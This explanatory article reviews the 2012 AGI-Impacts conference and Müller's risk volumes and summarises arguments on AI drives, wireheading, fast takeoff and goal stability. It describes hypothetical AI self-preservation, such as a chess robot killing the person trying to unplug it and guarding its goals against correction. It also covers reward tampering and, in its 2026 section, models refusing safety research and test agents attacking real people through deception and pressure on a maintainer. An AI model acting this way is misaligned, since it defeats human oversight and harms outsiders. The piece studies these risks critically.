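# The AGI-Impacts conference of 2012 and Vincent Müller's volumes on the risks of artificial intelligence (2014 and 2016)

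## The conference, the journal issue and the book

The Conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-Impacts) took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, unlike a chess program, which does only one. Nobody had built such a machine by 2012, and nearly all work in AI went into special-purpose software. The speakers discussed what would follow if somebody built an AGI. Nine of their contributions appeared in 2014 as a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher Vincent C. Müller. He republished them as a book in 2016, with two new chapters.

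### Two days in Oxford

AGI-Impacts came directly after AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers who wanted AI to return to its original aim of general intelligence. Ben Goertzel (2012), who announced both events on an AGI mailing list, called the series the only one devoted to creating "thinking machines at the human level and beyond". The host was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

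Bostrom and Müller were the academic organisers, according to Müller's editorial for the journal issue, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014). The research fellows Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg supported them, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side with help from Daniel Dewey and others. Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sandberg and Dewey later wrote for the volumes. Bostrom spoke at AGI-12 but has no paper in either the issue or the book. About 150 people attended AGI-12, and by Müller's account the vast majority of them also came to the two days on risk. A large part of the audience for the warnings about artificial general intelligence therefore hoped to build it, and Müller thanked them for having started the connection.

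The call for papers, preserved on the Oxford Martin School's event page, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), was a list of questions. How can one predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, and how might computer science, mathematics and philosophy combine to estimate it? Which lines of research deserve more effort, and which should people avoid? What would make advanced AI safe and predictable, and could the study of control methods lead to security protocols that engineers can implement? Another question was how the field could keep scientific rigour where no experiment is possible. On PhilEvents, in *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), the organisers asked for "the maximal amount of rigour that is possible for the subject area".

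The Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at either conference. Hobson (2012) reported in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* that Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, won it with a paper on unintended behaviour in powerful AI systems, written for AGI-12, the builders' conference.

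The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. Two invited speakers gave keynotes. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, presented the theory of his book *Liars and Outliers* that security has to become a wider discipline concerned with trust, and that many actors, including states, undermine that trust. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, used the example of a chess robot to argue that a machine with too simple a goal will protect itself and gather resources even if nobody programmed it to, according to the abstract in Omohundro (2012), *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*.

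That made thirteen contributions, and nine reached the journal. Müller required a text on time and then reviewed each one again himself, using plagiarism software, which he found very useful against sloppy referencing. Neither Schneier's keynote nor a talk by Carl Shulman is in the issue, but Shulman's talk is among the five recordings in *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, a forum post from the following months. Shulman spoke about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer. He asked whether people could use untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones. The organisers had planned the issue for 2013, but eight of the nine articles went online in April 2014, the ninth in May, and the editorial in June.

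### Müller's argument for studying the risk

Müller had to explain why academics should spend time on the dangers of something that did not exist. He began by remarking that human intelligence is nothing special among possible intelligences, so it is easy to imagine natural or artificial agents far superior to people. It also seemed to him that progress in AI was speeding up, and that intelligent machines, once invented, would speed it up further. He cited the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

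In his editorial for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) called the end point of this process superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People who share the world with such an intellect might lose control of their own future. Müller thought this could be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

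Müller's argument does not depend on AGI being close. He mentioned a poll he had conducted with Bostrom, in which experts gave machines of this kind a better than even chance of arriving by 2050, but he wanted a case that would hold without it. He gave the example of a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, which you would refuse to board. If AI could lead to extinction, he argued, a chance of about that size is "entirely sufficient to motivate the research", since most scientific and philosophical research has far less at stake.

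The argument is sound as far as it goes, though the plane makes it look simpler than it is. Müller picked the figure of 3% as an example and derived it from nothing. A passenger also has a cheap and certain remedy, which is to stay on the ground, and the counterpart of staying on the ground would be not to build the machine. Müller recommended only that people study it. For study to be worth its cost, it has to lower the danger. Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe, *L* for the loss, *r* for the share of the risk that research would remove, and *c* for what the research costs in the same units as the loss. The research pays if

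*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Müller's example covers the probability of a catastrophe (*p*) and the loss it would cause (*L*), but not the share of the risk that research could remove (*r*). When the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny *r* gives a large expected benefit. If eight billion people face a 3% risk, research that removes a thousandth of that risk saves 240,000 lives in expectation. But if nobody can do useful work on a machine of unknown design, *r* is zero and so is the expected benefit, however large the loss. Müller recognised this difficulty and asked in both editorials whether rigorous work was possible yet.

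### "Impacts" and "singularity"

The conference had "impacts" and "risks" in its name, but Müller kept only "risks" in the title of the journal issue because the submissions were mostly about danger. The call had invited papers on any effect AGI might have, including good ones.

Müller also commented on the word "singularity", then the popular term for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes impossible to predict. Only one submission had the word in its title or subtitle, and no author in the issue used it to describe the future of AI. Müller concluded that it was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", except for the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate around his 2010 article. He associated the word with transhumanism and with the forecasts of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who Müller thought equated intelligence with computing power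 and ignored the risks. Even the Singularity Institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter saw the situation differently, writing in March 2013 that the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable topic for science and philosophy. His comment is one of the endorsements on Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays, and endorsements are usually favourable. J. Mark Bishop, the only author to use the word "singularity" in Müller's 2016 book, used it to attack the idea.

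Industry leaders have since revived the word. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a July 2026 interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. This does not prove Müller wrong, because he had spoken only of academics. Altman also means something milder than Kurzweil did, a gradual change during which people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, rejected even this milder claim, because AI systems do not yet set their own goals or sustain themselves.

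### Eleven papers and one bestseller

The table lists the nine journal articles, which are also chapters of the book, followed by the two chapters that Müller added. The last column shows how many times readers had opened or downloaded each article on the journal's website by 9 June 2015, according to the journal's contents page for *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

| Author | Claim or question | Views |
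|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Even a chess machine can become a threat; build provably safe systems first | 17,559 |
| Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Famous predictions about AI were poor, the optimistic ones especially | 702 |
| Ted Goertzel | Further progress will depend more and more on work towards general AI | 194 |
| Miles Brundage | Machine ethics, the attempt to build morality into a machine, has deep limits | 526 |
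| Roman Yampolskiy | How to stop a machine from satisfying its goals by a worthless short cut | 144 |
| Ben Goertzel | A design called GOLEM may keep its benevolent goals while it improves itself | 52 |
| Alexey Potapov, Sergey Rodionov | A machine should learn values from more mature agents, not from rewards | 97 |
| András Kornai | A sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will come to see what is moral | 62 |
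| Anders Sandberg | Could an emulated brain suffer, and would it have rights? | 2,020 |
| Daniel Dewey | Strategies against a rise to superintelligence too fast for people to respond | book only |
| J. Mark Bishop | Machines will lack understanding; worry about military AI instead | book only |

Including the editorial's 1,075 views, the total is about 22,400, and Omohundro's article accounts for 78% of it. The median article had 194 views. Ben Goertzel's had 52, although it went online two days before Omohundro's. Omohundro's article had two citations by then, as did Kornai's, which had 62 views. Every other article had one citation, which may well be from Müller's editorial, since he cites them all.

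Publicity explains much of the gap. In April 2014 the journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, made Omohundro's article free to read and issued a press release through the news service Cision, titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* Its writer compared the argument to the plot of *The Terminator* and warned that a computer beaten at chess "could be a very sore loser". The science site Phys.org ran the text on 17 April under a calmer title, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014). Ten days later, in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, Omohundro (2014) reported that his paper was the most downloaded in the journal's history. He listed seventeen articles in five languages, including one in a Flemish newspaper about scientists designing the robots that would eventually murder us.

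By 11 May the count had passed 10,000. Self-Aware Systems' *Radio Shows* (2014), a post on the website of Omohundro's company, attributed the interest in the subject to recent warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and others. Those warnings may have helped keep the numbers rising. But if the post was referring to the newspaper article that Hawking wrote with three colleagues, that article cannot have started the rush, because it came out on 1 May, when the paper already held the record.

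Müller recalled that the journal issue had about 20,000 downloads in its first year and included three of the journal's five most downloaded papers. He wrote that the publishers therefore suggested a book with some recent material added. He presented this as interest in the whole issue, though only three of its eleven articles were in the top five. By then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had come out, and the press had taken up the fear that machines would kill everyone. A catalogue page listed Müller's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) as a 292-page book due on 9 December 2015, almost exactly three years after the conference. Bostrom was still not a contributor, but Müller now took his definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book and described Kornai's paper as denying one of Bostrom's theses.

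### Was it the first?

Müller opened his 2016 editorial by calling the book "the first edited volume on the risks of AI". *Singularity Hypotheses*, which he cites in both editorials, also has a serious claim to be the first. Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited it, and Springer published it in April 2013, a year before the journal issue, with a copyright date of 2012. The editors promised peer-reviewed essays on the likely consequences of a singularity, "in particular those associated with existential risks". One of the book's four parts is titled "Concerns about artificial superintelligence", and the contents list on Steinhart's site, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, names Omohundro and Yampolskiy as contributors to that part. Ben Goertzel co-wrote a chapter elsewhere in the book. A third of the authors or author teams in Müller's journal issue had thus already published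 in an edited volume dealing with the risks of AI.

In Müller's favour, the older book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, has a wider subject. It includes chapters on biological routes to superhuman intelligence and a long part for sceptics who think no singularity will happen. CRC Press's description of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* made the narrower claim that it was the first volume of collected chapters "dedicated to" the risks of AI, and the earlier publication of *Singularity Hypotheses* does not contradict this. In the description of the 2020 paperback, this became the safe claim that Müller's volume was "one of the first books".

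### Where the authors part ways

In 2016, Müller saw a divide opening between people who stress existential risk and people who stick to the older questions about whether machines can think or understand. His contributors do not fit into two camps. Omohundro holds that an AI with a simple goal is dangerous by default, and Dewey asks what could be done if such a system became superintelligent very quickly. Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Potapov and Rodionov accept that powerful machines may be built, and they look for designs that would give those machines good goals and keep the goals intact. Kornai expects machines to reach and keep good goals through reason, without a special design, while Brundage doubts any machine ethics can be relied on. Bishop thinks the machines that worry the others will never be built.

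## The case that AI with simple goals is dangerous by default

The argument that simple goals are dangerous starts with the machine's designers. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and the other excerpts from his journal paper that he posted with it in February 2013, Omohundro asks readers to imagine designing the control software for Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. The software needs a more detailed goal than "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm", because interceptors sometimes miss and each interception takes two of them, at $50,000 apiece. Incoming missiles may cost only a few hundred dollars, and some will land harmlessly in a field. The software therefore has to weigh the expected harm of letting a missile through against the cost of firing. Suppose a pair of interceptors works nine times in ten, and a hit on a certain building would do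 $10 million of damage. Spending $100,000 then makes sense only if the missile has more than about a 1.1% chance of hitting the building.

To make such trade-offs consistently, a designer needs a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. Economists call this rule a utility function. They call an agent rational if it picks the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs, and they have shown that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes act inconsistently. Because inconsistency is undesirable in important systems such as missile defence, Omohundro expects their designers to build agents that are at least approximately rational. He also expects military and commercial competition to make those agents increasingly autonomous.

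He writes the ideal as a formula. An agent lives for *n* time steps. At each step *t* it receives a sensory input Sₜ and then takes an action Aₜ. The rational action is

Aₜᴿ = argmax over Aₜ of Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁ᴿ, …, Aₙᴿ).

U is the utility of a whole sequence of inputs, P is the probability of that sequence given the actions, and the sum runs over every way the inputs could still continue. In words: for each action open to you now, list all the futures that might follow, multiply the value of each by its probability, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total, on the assumption that you will choose just as well at every later step. (In his post he writes Aₜᴿ where the candidate action Aₜ belongs, evidently a slip, since the maximisation would then have nothing to vary.)

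No real machine can follow this rule for long. Over *n* steps, with *s* possible inputs and *a* possible actions at each step, the straightforward computation takes on the order of *n* × *s*ⁿ × *a*ⁿ operations. With ten inputs, ten actions and twenty steps, that is 2 × 10⁴¹ operations, and a computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need several hundred thousand times the age of the universe to finish, so real agents have to approximate. According to Omohundro, as computing resources grow, the best approximation moves from simple reflexes through learning and deliberation to self-improvement, and any sufficiently powerful version shows the same problematic behaviour as the ideal.

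### The chess robot

In his Oxford keynote, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) illustrates that behaviour with a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. He argues that the robot would acquire drives, his word for subgoals that serve almost any final goal. An agent acts on a drive unless something explicitly contradicts it. He sorts the drives into four groups.

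The first danger is that a chess robot would protect itself, because it can't win games while unplugged. This undermines the assurance roboticists like to give nervous visitors that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot's model predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, its best action may be to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function penalises murder. The robot would also have reason to keep backup copies in several places, defend itself against hackers and protect its utility function. If someone changed that function to make the robot play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present utility function. In some cases an agent might accept a change, for example if it faced destruction and the new goal preserved part of the old one.

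The second group concerns resources. More computing power improves the robot's play, and money buys chess books and tutors. A utility function that counts only chess games does not distinguish between earning the money and robbing a bank. The third group concerns efficiency. Finding a better search algorithm takes effort once but improves every later game, so the robot should look for one early. It should also divide resources among its parts so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them.

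Self-improvement, the last group, extends this to the robot's whole design. To rebuild itself without losing its goal, the robot needs an explicit model of its own utility function. Every inconsistency it removes brings it closer to the ideal in the formula. So although real agents are only approximately rational, Omohundro thinks the approximation would improve until the robot behaved "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

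The derivation works for the robot he describes, but that robot has more than a simple goal. It also has a model of the world that includes plugs, banks and roboticists, and it can act on all of them. An ordinary chess engine has the same goal but none of the drives, because it represents only positions and can make only moves. The danger comes from combining a narrow goal with broad knowledge and broad powers, and the Iron Dome designer has a reason to supply only the narrow goal.

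### Proofs of safety, and what they rest on

Omohundro wants designers to limit the machine before they make it powerful, and to prove mathematically that the limits hold. They would first build a formal model of the hardware and programming environment, then use it to prove that the program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that keep these constraints in place. These limits would directly block the resource drives.

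He then proposes using the limited systems as scaffolding. A half-built stone arch falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. Similarly, the first provably safe systems would help people model human values and prove the safety of more powerful, less limited successors, which would do the same for the next generation.

He acknowledges a serious limitation: "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on." An agent whose goals conflict with its constraints would look for states in which the model misdescribes the machine. Attackers have already extracted secret keys from cryptographic systems through physical side effects that the formal model left out. He therefore wants both an external proof that the constraints hold and a utility function that favours obeying them. Either alone could fail, because a system's own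 understanding of a constraint may differ from ours. A proof about anything that acts in the physical world can at best show that the probability of failure is low, since even a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory.

A further difficulty is knowing what to prove. "Does no harm in a city" is much harder to state formally than "uses only this hardware", and he concedes that defining safety constraints for uncontrolled settings will probably take intelligent systems. The plan therefore needs intelligent systems to help define the constraints that are supposed to make such systems safe. The early systems could be narrow tools, so this is not a contradiction, but the hardest step comes in the middle of the plan, when the proofs have to extend from computers to the world.

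### Could have drives, or would have them?

The most careful criticism of the argument appeared in the same journal issue, in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They took Omohundro's earlier paper on drives, from 2008, as one of five case studies and split his thesis into two claims. The weak claim is that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives. They judge this "nearly certainly true", because every step the chess machine takes is consistent with its programming. The strong claim is that such an AI would very likely have them. They argue that this depends on assumptions Omohundro never defended.

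They expose the first assumption by using people as a counterexample. Armstrong and Bostrom had argued elsewhere that an AI could have any motivation a human can have. This claim is related to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If AIs could have any human motivation, a thesis about generic intelligent agents should also apply to humans, but it fits them badly. People do not maximise expected utility, many reject powerful careers, and some avoid becoming more rational on principle. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, thought learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. The strong claim therefore requires either that typical superintelligent AIs would differ in motivation from much of humanity, or that typical humans would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Both are possible,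 but Armstrong and colleagues found no real evidence for either in the paper.

The second assumption is that an agent gains more than it loses by becoming a utility maximiser. The standard argument is that others can exploit an agent whose choices fit no utility function, so that it keeps losing assets for nothing. But humans are exploitable in theory and mostly avoid going broke. A maximiser would also sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent unsure of its own values might reasonably decline to become one, and a group of agents might agree to forgo strict rationality to get along.

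The argument also assumes that one can make general claims about realistic agents with utility functions. Any sequence of decisions can be described as maximising some utility function, if the function is strange enough, so one can't predict anything about an agent just from describing it this way. The predictions depend on supposing that the function is simple, or at least simpler than human morality. Finally, the strong claim assumes that the drives would be strong enough for an agent to sacrifice anything else to them. An agent's desire for more resources is harmless if the agent will not hurt people to get them.

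The Iron Dome example in the later version of the argument partly answers the second objection, because an agent does not have to choose rationality if its designers have already built it in. The human counterexample is also somewhat weaker against a machine designed to pursue one measure. The other two assumptions stand. Müller raised a more basic doubt in his editorial, that superintelligence might not be an agent with goals at all. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless found the chess robot useful as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. A designer can ask where a particular AI differs from the model, and whether the difference makes it safer.

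They also counted it in the thesis's favour that critics kept proposing easy solutions and its defenders found a flaw in each one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the defenders were judging replies to their own argument.

### Wireheading and literal goals

Unlike the chess robot, which guards its utility function, a machine might corrupt its own, which poses a different danger. Yampolskiy calls this wireheading in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. A wireheading machine gets reward by tampering with the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's reward centre ignored food and water and pressed a lever for shocks until they died.

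His only two machine examples came from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to discover new rules of thumb and revise its own. One night it began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Another time, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers, so it received credit for everything good that happened.

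Some of the kinds of wireheading he distinguishes are much more worrying than others. A machine may trigger its own reward directly, swap its goal for an easier one, inflate the points it receives for an action, or get stuck repeating some small rewarded step. It may also revise its picture of the world so that part of its reward function no longer applies. These failures make the machine useless, and therefore fairly safe. But a machine might also turn all available matter into memory to store a larger reward number, kill the people who could interrupt its reward, or alter human desires so that people are easier to satisfy. In these cases, wireheading combines with the drives for resources and self-protection.

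There is also an indirect kind, in which the machine deceives its senses instead of changing its reward function. In the formula for rational action, the utility function scores sensory inputs, so an agent that can feed itself the inputs of a won chess game scores as well as one that wins.

Yampolskiy surveys the proposed remedies and finds a hole in each.

| Remedy | Objection |
|---|---|
| Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | Works for early systems; a superintelligence would break the protection or work on its designers |
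| Reset the reward function after each change | A series of temporary changes leads to the same place |
| Build in a revulsion against changing it | Same weaknesses as hiding it |
| Make the agent indifferent to changes in its goal | Indirect actions and third parties can get round this |
| Laws and outside supervision | Unlikely to work well on machines, though networked machines might police one another |
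| Competition, in which wireheading machines lose out | Fails if one superintelligence has no rivals |
| Let the agent learn its utility function | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie utility to the real world instead of a proxy | Nobody knows quite how |

Most researchers at the time favoured the remaining answer, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will refuse to wirehead. It judges each change by its present utility function. If that function values winning games of chess, the agent has no reason to raise the counter that records its wins, because doing so wins no games. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because before taking it he does not want anyone killed.

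Yampolskiy objects that Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas a real agent has to predict the effects of changing itself and will sometimes be wrong. Even at 99% accuracy, one decision in a hundred is wrong, so he argues that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would corrupt itself as soon as someone turned it on. He therefore calls the problem unsolved.

The conclusion is fair, but the calculation proves less than he thinks. He treats every decision as a decision about self-modification and every mistake as a disaster, but a mistake can also be rejecting a harmless change. An agent can also modify itself rarely and check for a long time beforehand. It follows that if an agent will make *m* risky changes in its life and its designers can tolerate a total risk of *e*, the chance of a disastrous error per change has to stay near *e*/*m*. For a million changes and a total risk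 of 1%, that is one in a hundred million, and nobody had shown how to achieve it.

An agent that never tampers with its reward can still do terrible things if its orders are badly worded. A superintelligence told to make all people happy might kill everyone (since nobody would then be unhappy), perform lobotomies, or surgically fix smiles on faces. Volunteers in the Open-Source Wish Project tried to word wishes such as immortality precisely. Their text covers healing rates, a spoken formula for rejuvenation and the ISO definition of a year, but readers still found enough flaws for a long list of corrections. Yampolskiy thinks an artificial language without ambiguity might help with a machine that is merely literal. It would not help with a hostile one, and a benevolent one with common sense would hardly need instructions. He concludes that the machine must have human common sense, which superintelligence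 does not guarantee.

### Fast takeoff and the need for an end to the danger

Even if one team solves all these problems, others may not. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers a future in which every AI project carries some risk of a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to respond while it is happening. In this future, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially with the number of projects. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance falls to a half after 69 projects and to about 5% after 300. Halving the risk per project only moves the halfway point to 138, so long-term survival depends on ending the risky period.

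The decay is exponential only if the risk per project stays roughly constant. If each project carried half the risk of the one before, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%, however many followed. Dewey has reason not to count on such a decline, because controlling an AI takes extra work that many projects will be unable or unwilling to do. A strategy also has to work even if governments regulate projects, restrict them or take them over. He finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly succeed.

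International coordination is the most familiar proposal, but it is hard to enforce. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, argue that in a divided world only a powerful global government could make a ban on self-improving agents work, and that support for one might come only after a spectacular accident. With a fast takeoff, the first such accident could be too destructive to recover from.

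A sovereign AI would be a superintelligence acting independently on a global scale, and it could prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. Its builders would have to get its goals right the first time. If they made a mistake, the AI's self-protective drives would hinder correction, leaving a system like the chess robot in control of the world.

In an AI-empowered project, people would keep the decisions and use the AI's abilities to end the danger. This requires less of the AI but more of its owners, who would hold power over everyone else. Turchin and colleagues point out that planning to use the first AI to take over the world also gives people a motive to militarise it. The remaining strategy, gaining a decisive advantage through some other technology, has much the same political problem. One route they list is using narrow AI to strengthen a nuclear power's ability to strike first,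 so that it can unify the world before superintelligence arrives, but this would replace one existential risk with another.

In his May 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey had judged complete plans "probably too hard" for lack of information. He recommended smaller steps that would leave later generations better informed, better coordinated and technically better prepared. He gave climate science as an example and said the process might last tens to hundreds of years. That timescale fits poorly with his exponential decline in the chance of survival, which halves about every seven years if there are ten projects a year with a 1% risk each.

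### What AI systems did in 2026

In 2014, the available evidence consisted of Eurisko and thought experiments. Researchers can now observe capable agents, but these are language models, and nobody has given them a utility function as simple as the chess robot's.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team tested whether four such models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. If self-protective drives were very likely in any capable agent, they might appear in this setting, since safety research can lead people to restrict or change a model. The team confirmed no case of sabotage. Two Claude models from the company Anthropic often refused to take part in safety research, but they did so openly, which is different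 from covert sabotage. The result is only modest evidence against the strong claim for these models, because a drive may be present but too weak to show, and later models are more capable.

An incident that summer suggests the opposite. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability, for which the institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. The agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents had tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and had created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among those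 that misbehaved.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which analyzes why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches its victims through software they rely on.

The incident strongly supports the weak claim, because a system with a limited task used deception against outsiders to pursue it, much as the chess robot breaks into computers for the sake of chess. It gives little support to the strong claim, which is about what almost any capable agent would do. The task was about hacking and the institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive, so one incident is little evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Neither this incident nor the sabotage study was a test of whether a model would resist shutdown or tamper with its own reward, so the self-protective drives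 and wireheading need separate evidence.

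## The proposals for giving AI good values, and the doubts about them

An AI that protects its goals, as Omohundro's chess robot does, is dangerous if the goals are bad, but the same protection would be welcome if they were good. Somebody would still have to give the machine good goals and make sure they stayed intact while it rewrote itself. Ben Goertzel worked mainly on preserving the goals, and Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov worked on where they should come from.

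### GOLEM, an outside judge for a machine that rewrites itself

Goertzel wanted an AI that could improve itself beyond its makers' understanding and still pursue the goals they had given it. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, called such a system steadfast and sketched a design for one. A friend had joked that the machine needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. In the journal issue, he presented the developed design as GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, which can be built around many kinds of AI system. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, lists its eight components and distinguishes a fixed GOLEM, in which some components never change, from an adaptive one, in which any of them can change.

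| Component | Job | In a fixed GOLEM |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Governs what the system does now | Replaceable |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Replaceable |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | Replaceable |
| Memory Manager | Decides which observations to store or delete | Replaceable |
| Historical Repository | Holds the record of past states, actions and surroundings | Structure fixed |
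| Tester | Checks a new Predictor against that record | Fixed |
| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal | Fixed |
| Metaprogram | Runs the search and makes the replacements | Fixed |

Suppose a GOLEM system runs a city's water supply. Its Goal Evaluator gives 10 points to a future in which everyone has clean water and none to any other. The Metaprogram asks the Searcher for programs that might do better than the present one. For each candidate *P*, the Predictor estimates the probability of every possible future *W*, and the Metaprogram works out an expected score:

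V(*P*) = Σ Pr(*W* | *P*) × G(*W*).

G(*W*) is the Goal Evaluator's score for a future, and the sum runs over all futures. Suppose the present program has an 80% chance of keeping the water clean, and so a score of 8. One candidate to replace it is a better engineer, with a 95% chance and a score of 9.5. Another is cleverer but would use the pipes to make money, which leaves a 30% chance of clean water and a score of 3. The Metaprogram installs the better engineer. In later cycles it can also replace the Searcher and the Predictor, but the Tester must first check that a new Predictor would have forecast past events well.

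The cleverest candidate program loses because the Goal Evaluator scores it by the old goal. The Evaluator is therefore the part meant to keep the goals fixed, and in the 2010 version it sits entirely outside the system. Goertzel also made preserving the whole arrangement one of the goals, so a program likely to dismantle it would score badly.

Goertzel has not proved that this works. In 2010 he conjectured that it could be proved if the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware, and he said he had got partway through a proof. In 2021 he still described only a sketch of a formal argument that GOLEM may be steadfast. When a reader raised wireheading, he answered that the system could do it only by changing its Goal Evaluator or the arrangement around it, so a proof that these stay the same would rule out wireheading.

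That reply deals with direct tampering, but the scores also depend on the Predictor, and the Tester can compare Predictors only on past data. Two Predictors may give the same results for everything in the Repository but different forecasts of what a far more intelligent program would do to the world. A bad forecast could then give a dangerous program a high score even though the goals had not changed.

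Goertzel thought his first assumption posed the harder problem. As the world changes, the details of a goal have to change too to preserve its spirit, and he called that spirit very subjective. A second GOLEM system could supervise the Goal Evaluator, but it would need its own evaluator, and the series has to end somewhere. He considered ending it with the pooled judgement of humanity. But he saw that a superhuman AI would influence what people want, so the system would not keep to its original human goals for ever.

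Goertzel has since lost confidence in fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he expects an AI at or above the human level to find ways around whatever its builders have made unchangeable, or to persuade or bribe someone to change it. This is the main objection to the fixed GOLEM, which depends on a few simple components withstanding a system that becomes much more intelligent than the people who wrote them.

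Goertzel now prefers metagoals, which are goals about how a system may change its goals. One kind requires every round of self-modification to shrink the system's distance from a stable condition by at least a constant factor. If each round leaves 90% of the distance, twenty rounds leave about 12%. A theorem guarantees that any such process converges on the stable condition, but a real AI's self-modifications may not meet the requirement, and the stable condition may not be one its builders wanted.

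In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel added that vetting deliberate changes is not enough, because goals also wear away through forgetting, damage and tampering. He argues that a system really has a goal only if the rest of its mind would regrow the goal after someone deleted it. If this repair works, it can keep small changes from accumulating. Suppose each change moves the system at most one unit from its goal, and repair then removes half of the total deviation. The deviation after each repair always stays below one unit, whereas without repair a thousand changes could add up to a thousand units. But a reader of the essay noticed that such a system might mistake a justified correction for damage and restore a goal that people had good reason to remove.

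*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving system in which agents evolve together with the evaluators that grade them, and only the code for scoring and orchestration stays fixed. The evaluators can grade tasks that have no answer key, but they first have to do well on tasks that have one, and nobody has an answer key for the goals of a superintelligence.

### Learning values from more mature agents

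GOLEM depends on somebody having already written down good goals. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, the preprint of their journal paper, doubt that anyone can. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI's possible models of the world are all the computer programs that would reproduce its observations so far. A program *l* bits long gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so a model ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all these models. No computer can do this exactly, but a problem that affects even an ideal learner will probably affect real ones.

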